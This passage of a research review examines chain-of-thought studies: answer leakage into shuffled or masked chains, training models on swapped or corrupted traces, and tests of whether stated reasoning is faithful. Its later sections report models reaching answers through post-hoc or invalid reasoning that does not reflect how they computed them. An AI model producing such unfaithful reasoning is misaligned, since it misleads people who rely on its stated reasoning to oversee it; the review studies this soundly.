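Leakage explained less on other tests. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4 per cent of the first correct immediate answers came before the answer appeared in the chain, partly because the readers had already learned some of the material. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the solver must work out who owns, drinks or lives in what, and the answer is a whole grid. On these puzzles, 40.1 per cent of the first correct immediate answers came before the complete grid appeared, but by then the chain already contained 82.8 per cent of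 the grid's entries on average. Readers that could continue reasoning needed only 37.7 per cent of the entries.

As a control, *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* hid the answer in tests with GPT-OSS-120B on AIME, and combined this with removing the question, masking all letters in the chain and shuffling its lines.

| Other damage | Answer visible | Answer masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 73.3% |
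| Lines shuffled | 90.9% | 71.3% |
| Letters masked | 96.0% | 68.1% |
| Letters masked, lines shuffled | 90.6% | 51.8% |
| Question removed | 89.3% | 63.7% |
| Question removed, lines shuffled | 91.3% | 65.7% |
| Question removed, letters masked | 92.8% | 18.8% |
| Question removed, letters masked, lines shuffled | 54.0% | 3.6% |

Masking the answer alone lowers the model's score by 18 points to 73.3 per cent, so the model doesn't depend entirely on copying. Shuffling the lines as well lowers the score by only another 2 points, which is the best evidence in the study that a reader doesn't need the lines in order. In this condition the model has the question, the prose and the remaining calculations to work from.

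Order matters more when the other cues are removed. Shuffling the lines lowers the score by 5.4 points when the letters are masked but the answer is visible, and by 16.3 points when the answer is masked too. When the question is also removed, the score falls from 18.8 to 3.6 per cent. Redundancy would produce this pattern. The question, the wording, the stated answer and the order of the lines each help the reader, and any one of them can be removed without much loss as long as the others remain. The abstract's conclusion that prose is redundant holds only while the answer or the question is available.

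Masking digits reduced the score to 0 in every condition, which is almost inevitable when the test's answers are numbers and models score about 0 without a chain of thought.

A chain with its answer masked may still leave the reader only one step to do. In the example about number bases, masking 70 leaves "21+49". *The Readout Shortcut* estimates how common this is in school mathematics by cutting chains off before they first mention the answer. In 74 to 77 per cent of cases, a single operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence would produce the answer. Given the shortened chains, the study's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 45.1 per cent of the problems where one operation was enough and 22.5 per cent of the others, compared with 10.6 per cent without a chain. Removing answer statements, as Wang and Wei did, therefore rules out direct copying but doesn't show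 that the reader followed the argument.

### Where the answer stands

For small models, the position of the answer can matter more than the order of the steps. *The Readout Shortcut* shuffled every step of a chain except the answer step, which stayed at the end. This recovered 99 per cent of the accuracy that the Qwen model had lost to a full shuffle, and 93 per cent for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A related test placed the answer step at five positions in the shuffled chain. Qwen's accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent with the step at the front to 68.5 per cent with it three quarters of the way through, then jumped to 99.2 per cent at the end.

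These models tended to repeat whatever number the last line presented as the answer. When the experimenter added a sentence with a wrong answer to the end of a correct chain, the models repeated the wrong number in 87 to 95 per cent of cases. A bare number in the same place had much less effect, so the wording mattered as well as the position. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and the models with 7 or 8 billion repeated the wrong number less often. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did so in only 9.5 per cent of cases.

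Larger models also resisted false answers in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*. GPT-OSS-120B still scored 91.3 per cent when "Thus answer: 123." was added to an AIME chain three times as often as the true answer occurred. With the lines shuffled, its score fell from 90.9 to 86.3. The model was therefore not just choosing the most frequent candidate. But 123 was unrelated to the calculations, and a wrong number that seemed to follow from them would be a harder test.

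If a small model loses accuracy under a step shuffle mainly because the last line moves, it should no longer tolerate shuffling on tasks that have no final number to find. *The Readout Shortcut* tested this with logical deduction problems that have three lettered options. Shuffling the steps lowered Qwen's accuracy from 89.5 to 39.5 per cent and Llama's from 43.1 to 9.2 per cent. The paper reports that the models kept 44 and 21 per cent of their accuracy, but it measures from zero rather than from the one in three expected by guessing. Measured from chance, Qwen kept 11 per cent of its advantage and Llama fell below chance.

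These problems are weak evidence about reasoning, however. The study used only chains that had led to a correct answer, and Qwen had answered only 34.4 per cent of the problems correctly, about what guessing would give. Many of those chains must have been lucky, and they may have contained little reasoning for a shuffle to disrupt. Qwen's result was less extreme on a second task, tracking objects as people swap them, where it kept 45.5 per cent of its advantage over guessing and Llama kept 6.8 per cent.

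### Reading a chain and writing one

Finished chains can also be scored to choose the best of several for the same question. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, sampled ten chains per question and selected one by the model's confidence in its wording, a method that is supposed to favour sound reasoning. Shuffling the steps before scoring changed the accuracy of the selected answers by less than one percentage point on average. They conclude that these confidence scores reflect fluency within each step more than the logical links between steps.

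Some individual results changed by more than the average, in both directions. On GPQA, shuffling lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's selected answers from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent and raised that of Phi-3.5-mini from 21.7 to 27.8. Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so selection gave Phi no benefit that shuffling could remove. Kim and Kim's conclusion fits Qwen's mathematics results, which didn't change, but the GPQA results suggest that step order sometimes affects the scores. *CRoS* uses the drop in an answer's probability after a shuffle as a reward in training.

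All these experiments put the complete chain in front of the reader. If a chain has steps s₁ to s_T and σ is a random order, they measure

p(answer | question, s_σ(1), …, s_σ(T)).

Every step is available when the reader responds, whatever the order. A model that writes from left to right is in a different position, because it has to produce each step from the earlier ones:

p(s_k | question, s₁, …, s_(k−1)).

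To write "So 31 eggs remain" first, the generator would have to compute the result before writing down 36. The shuffled egg text can begin with that sentence only because the generator wrote it last. So if shuffling the steps doesn't change a reader's answer, that is no evidence that the generator could have written them in any order or done without them.

A model can use a finished solution that it could rarely have written itself. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the readers in Cheng and colleagues' study, solved 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems with its own reasoning, while the generators solved between 70 and 84 per cent. When the readers were given the generators' complete chains, they came within 0.2 points of the generators on average.

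Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, tested the writing order directly by telling models to give the answer before the reasoning. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model from 2024, fell by as much as 67 per cent of its usual level, to about 23 per cent on GSM8K. (A newer reasoning model can avoid the problem by reasoning at length before it begins its reply.)

LLaDA, a diffusion language model, lost at most 14 per cent of its usual accuracy. Diffusion models start with a fully masked text and fill it in over many rounds, keeping the highest-confidence tokens and predicting the rest again. LLaDA can therefore leave the answer at the start of the text masked while it fills in the reasoning that follows.

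Yu and colleagues measured when LLaDA settled its answers to arithmetic problems of increasing difficulty. For X + Y + Z, it settled the answer after about 10 of its 256 rounds. For (X − Y × Z) × W, it took about 203. When they made LLaDA fill in its text from left to right, it settled the answer after 10 to 13 rounds at every level of difficulty. Without that constraint, it tended to settle easier parts of the text before a difficult answer, even though the order on the page had changed. Even so, it got almost none of the hardest problems right.

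*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* suggests that its results could lead to models that write their reasoning in parallel, but acknowledges that it tested only the extraction of answers. Some early evidence from diffusion models is not very encouraging. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compared diffusion models that could fill in text in any order with the same models restricted to writing left to right. The any-order models were competitive and often better with one attempt per problem, but the left-to-right models gained more from many attempts. The problems that the any-order models could solve were largely a subset of those that the left-to-right models could solve.

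*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites a model's reasoning so that each conclusion comes before the steps that led to it. People can still follow the reordered reasoning when they read it, but it is hard to train other models to write reasoning like it.

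## Training models on shuffled, swapped or wrong reasoning

Models can often use a finished chain of thought they are given even when its lines are out of order, as the mathematics results in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* showed. A model trained on disordered chains has a harder task, because it will write its own chains out of order and has to reach an answer as it writes them.

In these experiments, researchers damage the reasoning traces in the training data but usually keep the questions and correct answers. They then give the trained model ordinary questions, and it writes its own trace and answer. The natural lower baseline is a model trained on the same questions and answers without traces.

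### Swapped traces for mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It ranks each cell n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) estimates the steps remaining. Here h(n) is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm takes the open cell with the lowest f, closes it, adds its free neighbours to the open list and repeats until it closes the goal.

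Each operation becomes one line of the trace. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the start is 1 + 2 = 3 grid steps from the goal, ignoring obstacles, so its line is "close 1 3 c0 c3". A free neighbour at (1, 4) is one step from the start and two from the goal, so its line is "create 1 4 c1 c2".

The validator program replays these lines and keeps its own two lists. It rejects the whole trace if even one operation enters a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different route from the one in the answer. A separate test passes the answer if its moves are legal and end at the goal, even by a detour.

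The models used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture but were not pretrained. Each was trained on 500,000 mazes with correct routes. Depending on the model, the route followed the correct trace, a trace from a different maze, or no trace. Some models were trained on mazes built with Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, and others on grids with randomly scattered walls. The table shows the percentage of correct routes on 1,000 test mazes of each kind. Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have no loops, while cave mazes have open chambers.

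| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

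The models trained on swapped traces wrote traces for mazes other than the ones they were given, and none of those traces passed the validator. They then gave correct routes through the given mazes, so they must have worked these out from the mazes themselves. On Wilson mazes, swapped traces gave 105 per cent of the benefit of correct ones, or (83.3 − 10.0)/(79.9 − 10.0). The extra 5 per cent means little, because a gap of 3.4 points on 1,000 mazes is at the edge of what chance would produce, even before counting variation between training runs.

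Swapped traces have a much larger advantage on caves and random walls, and this held up when Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training from a different random start. But they report no model trained on random walls without traces, so the 95.4 per cent shows that swapped traces did better there than correct ones, but not that they did better than no traces.

Training on correct traces may also have made it harder for models to complete a long search log, which could explain part of the gap. Across the five test sets, the model trained on random walls with correct traces produced malformed traces 31 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for its counterpart trained on swapped traces. Models sometimes kept writing until they ran out of space.

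In an experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve. It was 64.7 per cent with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8 with half and 60.0 with three quarters. It then rose again, and training on fully swapped traces matched or beat training on correct ones. Among correct answers, the share with valid traces fell steadily as more traces were swapped. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in the traces.

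*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) offers some support. Its models were best at finding shortest paths after training on long traces with systematic backtracking, and worst after training on less predictable traces that mixed two ways of exploring. However, the study varied how efficient the search in each trace was, not whether the trace belonged to the problem. The U-shaped curve may also have a simpler cause. A half-swapped set of 50,000 mazes contains only 25,000 examples of each kind of trace, so the model has less data to learn either one.

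### School mathematics with checkable steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. They trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems needing up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems needing up to 23.

Their running example is the following problem, paraphrased here. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a part of the gut). A salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. A manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have? All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts.

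| Quantity | Step in the trace |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w = 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | A = 3 + w = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q = A = 21 |
| Organs per manatee | m = Q + w = 39, remainder 16 |
| Organs per marsh | z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, remainder 14 |

The walruses are a distraction, and the last two quantities don't appear in the problem but follow from how the habitats, animals and organs are nested. Because the quantities each step requires are known from the generator, a program can check that every name has a definition, every step uses the right inputs, the arithmetic is correct and the trace ends at the quantity in the question. Calculating organs per manatee as A + w would fail the check, even though A and Q are both 21.

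To make shuffled traces, Puduppully and colleagues shuffled together all the tokens in the first part of each trace. At the 30 per cent setting, the first two sentences of the example become a jumble that begins "='s Man. 21. w 18; 3 +eum Def Salt", and the last three stay intact. Because they always scrambled whole sentences, the 10 per cent setting scrambles 21 per cent of the tokens on average, and the 30 per cent setting scrambles 29 per cent.

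The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Most problems in the first column are short.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
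| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Scores around 15 per cent indicate almost no ability, because a program that always answered 0 would be right about that often. Zero is a common answer in these problems because a product is zero whenever one of its factors is. Beyond the training range, the models trained with swapped traces and with no traces both score close to 15 per cent.

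Shuffling the first 10 per cent of sentences did not measurably reduce accuracy. The apparent gain at 23 operations is noise, since two runs with correct traces differed by more than ten points there. The opening sentences usually just restate a number from the problem, such as "w = 18", so the model can do without them. None of the model's traces passed the checker, but the checker rejects a trace if any part of it is unreadable.

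At the 30 per cent setting, the model loses much of the benefit of correct traces on long problems, but it still keeps 68 per cent at 15 operations and 39 per cent at 20. One solution shows how it keeps some of the benefit. The model began with a jumble of tokens that included 13, the correct number of supermarkets in one district. The problem does not state that number, and finding it takes several operations. The model later used the 13 in a well-formed sentence to calculate the next quantity, so it had evidently done useful arithmetic while writing text that no reader could follow. In another solution, it used a 5 from the jumble where it needed 19 and got the wrong answer.

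The swapped traces contained nothing the model could use in this way. In one problem, a bass has 11 of a certain bone, a shark has the same number of another bone, and the question is how many bones the shark has. The model wrote three lines setting canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings to 0, then correctly answered 11. For a problem about lizards in a zoo, it wrote almost the same three lines and again answered correctly.

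Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, including irrelevant ones. On problems with 15 operations, these models were less accurate than the model trained on minimal traces. On problems with 23 operations, however, they scored 68.7 and 67.0 per cent in two runs, compared with 47.3 to 58.5 per cent in three runs with minimal traces. Training on longer traces may have prepared them for longer problems. At 15 operations, only 40 per cent of the traces they generated contained no unnecessary step, compared with 99.9 per cent for the model trained on minimal traces. A concise trace is therefore weak evidence that a model has planned which quantities it will need.

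### Comparing swapped traces with no traces

A model trained on other problems' reasoning answered 82 per cent of problems correctly, which is unremarkable because the model without reasoning traces answered 88 per cent. Puduppully and colleagues report only one run without traces, but all four of their runs with swapped traces scored lower, between 79.9 and 81.7 per cent.

Valmeekam and colleagues include a similar comparison in an appendix. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search traces written out in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of their small models, because fine-tuning on swapped traces raised accuracy far above its original level. However, the swapped traces gave no benefit over fine-tuning without traces.

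| Model and test | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces | Retained benefit of swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, Wilson mazes | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 105% |
| Small model, depth-first mazes | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson mazes | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 | Too little benefit to measure |
| Qwen3-8B, depth-first mazes | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 | −8% |
| School mathematics, up to 15 operations | 87.6 | 100.0 | 81.7 | −48% |
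| School mathematics, 15 operations | 24.7 | 98.8 | 19.9 | −6% |

Only the small maze models benefited from training on swapped traces. On depth-first mazes, correct traces raised Qwen3-8B's score by 21 points, while swapped ones lowered it slightly. On cave mazes, Qwen3-8B scored highest without traces, at 61.5 per cent, compared with 53.4 per cent with correct traces and 38.1 per cent with swapped ones.

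Qwen3-8B's score of 99.7 per cent also shows that a model can solve Wilson mazes without writing out a search, so the small model's score of 10.0 per cent reflects how poorly it learned from routes alone. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining may have included maze problems. Swapped traces could have helped the small model learn because every line follows the geometry of the grid. To predict which cells a search will visit next, a model must learn which cells are neighbours, which helps in any maze. Replacing the swapped traces with random or repeated tokens of the same length would test this explanation, since those tokens would add length without geometry.

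The form of the answer may also matter. A maze route is a long series of moves, so a model can work through the maze one move at a time while writing its answer. An iGSM answer is a single number, so a model with a useless trace has to compute it almost at once. It can do this for short problems but not for long ones, which fits the drop in accuracy with swapped traces from nearly 100 per cent at four operations to 20 per cent at fifteen.

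Puduppully and colleagues offer a related explanation for the different results on unfamiliar problems. The unfamiliar mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, while the harder mathematics problems needed longer chains of calculation. The researchers cite Pfau and others (2024), where meaningless filler tokens could replace a chain of thought on a task whose parts a model can compute in parallel, but apparently not on one that requires successive steps.

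### Correct answers with invalid traces

Models can also produce invalid traces after training only on valid ones. In the mathematics study, the model trained on correct traces got 4,047 of 4,096 problems right at 15 operations, and only 20 of those answers had invalid traces. At 23 operations, 750 of its 2,376 correct answers (31.6 per cent) had invalid traces. Training for twice as long hardly changed this. In a separate experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, the share of correct answers with invalid traces also rose, from 12 per cent on mazes of familiar difficulty to 48 per cent on the hardest ones.

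Of the 750 invalid traces in the mathematics study, 366 had faults that a program could detect without seeing the problem. Most of these did not follow the required format. The other 384 looked sound unless compared with the problem. All but seven of them used the wrong quantity in a step. In 234 cases, the final answer was still correct because the wrong quantity led to the same value as the right one. In one such trace, the model added 7 to an owl's number of cells instead of its number of organs, and both were 0. In another 119 cases, the answer was correct because the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

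Slips like these leave the final answer correct unusually often in iGSM, where every quantity is one of 23 numbers and many are zero. With ordinary numbers, more of them would have produced wrong answers, so the 31.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate for other kinds of mathematics. The slips also do not show that the traces were unfaithful.

The checker confirms that a step uses the right quantities but not that the step combines them correctly. At 23 operations, it passed 109 traces that ended in wrong answers.

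### Damaged steps in long chains of thought

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) moved beyond the small, artificial settings of school mathematics and mazes to damage the long chains of thought that developers use to train reasoning models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from 2024, on 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that backtracks and checks its work as it goes. A third model divided the solutions into steps wherever the reasoning changed direction. Li and colleagues shuffled, deleted or replaced steps but left the tidy explanation at the end of each solution intact.

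The paper's subtitle is "Structure, not content, is what matters!" The table shows average scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with the model's score before fine-tuning as the lower reference point.

| Training data | Average score | Retained benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2 | 0% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 | 100% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 | 73% |
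| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2 | 83% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 64% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | Far below 0% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 | 67% |
| Two thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2 | 25% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 16% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | −38% |
| All steps replaced with other problems' steps | 44.5 | −79% |

Li and colleagues print 56.7 as the average for the model before fine-tuning, but its four scores average 54.2, the figure they give elsewhere in the paper. Using 54.2, the model trained on fully shuffled steps scores about two points above the model before fine-tuning. Using 56.7, it would appear to score below it.

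The results support half of the subtitle. Order matters, since shuffling all the steps removed most of the benefit even though each step still concerned the right problem. More than 92 per cent of responses from the model trained on shuffled steps opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Its responses were also longer than normal, so a lack of text does not explain the loss.

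Results in the same table contradict the claim that content doesn't matter. Randomising every digit lowered the score far more than any other change. The model trained on that data had learned to write random numbers, so its score of 2.7 may reflect an inability to state an answer as much as an inability to reason, but the numbers are content in either case. When 70 per cent of the digits are randomised, about 37 per cent remain correct, because 30 per cent are untouched and a random digit matches the original one time in ten. The model could still learn from those digits and the wording around them.

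Fully shuffled solutions and solutions with replaced steps both lack a sensible order, but the shuffled steps belong to the right problem. The model trained on shuffled solutions scored 11.6 points higher than the one trained on solutions with replaced steps, so the content of the steps must matter.

The comparison between structure and content also depends on how much of each is damaged. Shuffling a third of the steps lowered scores about as much as randomising 70 per cent of the digits, and there is no common scale for the two kinds of damage. Small differences between conditions are unreliable too. One of the four tests has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the overall average by 0.8 points. Removing 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the sentences with phrases such as "wait" gave averages of 62.3, 65.9 and 63.0, with no consistent trend.

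Deleting all the steps leaves only the final explanations, so this is the closest condition in the study to training without traces. Measured against its score of 49.5, fully shuffled steps keep 39 per cent of the benefit instead of 16. Replaced steps still give worse results than no steps, as swapped traces did in school mathematics. Li and colleagues' few thousand examples may also have been too few for the model to learn to ignore irrelevant reasoning, which the small maze models could learn to do from 500,000 examples.

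The published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), drops the subtitle. Its abstract still calls structure critical, but makes the more defensible claim that training on solutions with wrong content brings significant gains, while training on solutions with broken structure brings smaller gains or does harm.

The harm from deleting reasoning steps depends on which model wrote the solutions. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), researchers randomly deleted 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the steps from solutions by gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. The deletions did much more damage to the gpt-oss-120b solutions' value as training data. Deleting 20 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's steps even raised Qwen3-8B's score on one hard mathematics test by 5 per cent of its original value, which suggests that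 many of those steps were redundant.

A wrong final answer is a mild form of damage, because most of the steps before it can still be correct. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written solutions with wrong answers can work better than training on correct solutions written by people. The paper attributes this to differences between the distributions of the two kinds of text. The comparison therefore varies style as well as correctness, so it does not show that errors are harmless.

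### Reinforcement learning after corrupted training

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several solutions to the same question, and training compares each solution's reward with the group average. If the reward depends only on the answer, invalid reasoning that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as valid reasoning.

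In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested whether GRPO can repair the effects of bad training data. They used OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, and school math problems from GSM8K. They identified six kinds of error in the model's own failed solutions, such as using the wrong operator or skipping a step. A program then put one of these errors into the first or last equation of a correct solution and recalculated everything after it.

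They also varied whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong, and corrupted between 10 and 100 per cent of the solutions. This gave 6 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 360 training sets, plus one with no corruption. After fine-tuning on each set, they applied GRPO with uncorrupted questions and answers. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was correct, so the scores are higher than for single attempts.

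Before GRPO, training on correct solutions gave 43.6 per cent accuracy, while training on fully corrupted ones gave an average of 13.8 per cent. Pairing correct steps with a wrong final answer did the most harm, and pairing wrong steps with the correct answer did the least. After GRPO, average accuracy was about 60 per cent at every level of corruption. The worst of the 360 training sets ended only 1.8 points below the 60.7 per cent reached with correct solutions. Accuracy before GRPO had almost no correlation with accuracy after it.

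The model reached only 35.0 per cent when trained with GRPO without fine-tuning, so the corrupted solutions had taught it something useful. Misra and colleagues argue that it had learned the form of a solution. To test this, they fine-tuned the model on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO it scored 69.3 per cent, well above the model first fine-tuned on thousands of correct solutions.

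Part of this advantage comes from the marking, which required the answer in an exact format. A model that had never seen the format could lose marks for correct answers, and a few examples of any quality would fix that. The gap also shrank with more attempts. When one success in 32 attempts was enough, GRPO alone reached 80.1 per cent, and the other starting points did less than 10 points better. Eight examples with true sums led to only 60.9 per cent, compared with 69.3 per cent for examples with false sums. Training on false sums is unlikely to work better than training on true ones, so the difference probably reflects variation between small training sets or runs.

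Misra and colleagues say that GRPO "unlearns" corrupted reasoning, but they measured only answers. In Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments, where a program could also check the traces, GRPO improved the answers without improving the reasoning. It raised the accuracy of the small model trained on Wilson mazes with swapped traces from 83.3 to 99.5 per cent, but still none of the model's traces was valid. The model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces improved from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent on such mazes, while the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

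## Testing faithfulness by corrupting the stated reasoning

In the maze and school mathematics experiments, models often gave correct answers after invalid steps. Checking a trace with a program can identify those steps, but it doesn't show whether the trace, valid or not, affected the answer. To test this, researchers corrupt a model's stated reasoning before it answers. If the answer doesn't change, they argue that the reasoning didn't produce it and so can't be a faithful account of how the model reached it.

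Suppose a model has written the egg solution, "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31", and an experimenter deletes the second step. If the model still answers 31, it may have settled on that number before it wrote anything, or it may have used both steps the first time and redone the subtraction when that step was missing. The unchanged answer shows that the model settled on 31 in advance only if the experimenter can rule out that it redid the subtraction.

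### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four versions of the test on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences.

In the first version, early answering, Lanham and colleagues cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence of five, the other four made no difference to the answer. They call such reasoning post-hoc because the model writes it after the conclusion is fixed.

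In the second version, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question said that 30 per cent of the people in an invented country own a television, and that 24 per cent of those own at least four. The mistake changed 24 to 20. The original model then calculated 20 per cent of 30 per cent and got 6 per cent. This was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67 per cent instead of the correct 7.2 per cent.

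The last two columns of the table show roughly what share of answers changed (on a scale from 0 to 1), averaged over the points where the researchers cut the chain or inserted the mistake.

| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
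| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Finishing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The answers depended on the chain of thought most for algebra and logic questions, and hardly at all for easy science questions. Gains in accuracy don't explain this difference. On LogiQA, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only one point but changed many answers, so it must have made almost as many answers wrong as it corrected.

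Mistakes changed more answers than cuts did on every test. Randomness may explain part of that difference, because the model generated the rest of the chain again after each mistake, and a new continuation of an undamaged chain would also sometimes end in a different answer.

The third version replaced the whole chain with a row of dots to test whether extra tokens alone let a model do calculation that it doesn't write down. The dots never raised accuracy and slightly lowered it on some tests. In the fourth, a model that had not seen the question reworded the beginning of each chain, and accuracy hardly changed. Because rewording keeps the meaning, a changed answer would have counted against faithfulness by suggesting that the choice of words carried information hidden from a human reader.

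Lanham and colleagues also compared how often writing a chain of thought changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often with larger models and easier sums. The researchers conclude that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks, and suggest choosing a less capable model where faithful explanations matter.

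### How accuracy affects the score

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison with three families of open models. Their measure of unfaithfulness, taken from Lanham and colleagues, is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Larger Llama 2 models were less faithful by this measure. But some very small models also scored as highly unfaithful, because they favoured one answer letter regardless of the question.

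To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues reordered the answer options and measured how often a model without a chain of thought picked the same letter as before. They divided the unfaithfulness score by that share. Accuracy explained 2.5 per cent of the variation in the original scores and 74 per cent of the variation in the corrected ones. The researchers doubt that a measure so closely tied to accuracy measures faithfulness, because a more accurate model does not necessarily explain itself less honestly.

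Some of that correlation probably comes from the correction itself. A model that always picks A repeats its letter every time, so its score is divided by 1. An accurate model still picks the correct option after it moves, so with four options it repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time. If its original score was 0.9, the corrected score is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. The correction therefore raises the scores of accurate models even if they use their chains the same way other models do.

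The objection holds even without the correction. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly without a chain and a share b correctly with one, it must be right both times on a share of at least a + b − 1. For ARC Easy in the table above, at least 0.96 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.92, or 92 per cent, of the answers had to agree, however the model used its chains. For algebra, the two accuracies add up to less than 1, so they set no minimum. A model that answers every question correctly with and without a chain would get the worst possible score, so the measure can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that finds the questions easy.

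Comparison with human labels also gives reason to doubt purpose-built measures of faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested several automatic measures on chains that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful. Each was scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, where guessing gives 0.5. Treating every wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built measure. A language model asked to judge the chains scored 0.782.

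The annotators found 69 per cent of the unfaithful chains among wrong answers, where none of the purpose-built measures did detectably better than chance. By contrast, the measure that Bentham and colleagues examined assigns unfaithfulness mainly to models that are usually right. The human labels are not a reliable standard either, because annotators see only the text, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned against judging faithfulness by how good an explanation looks.

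### Filler that helps

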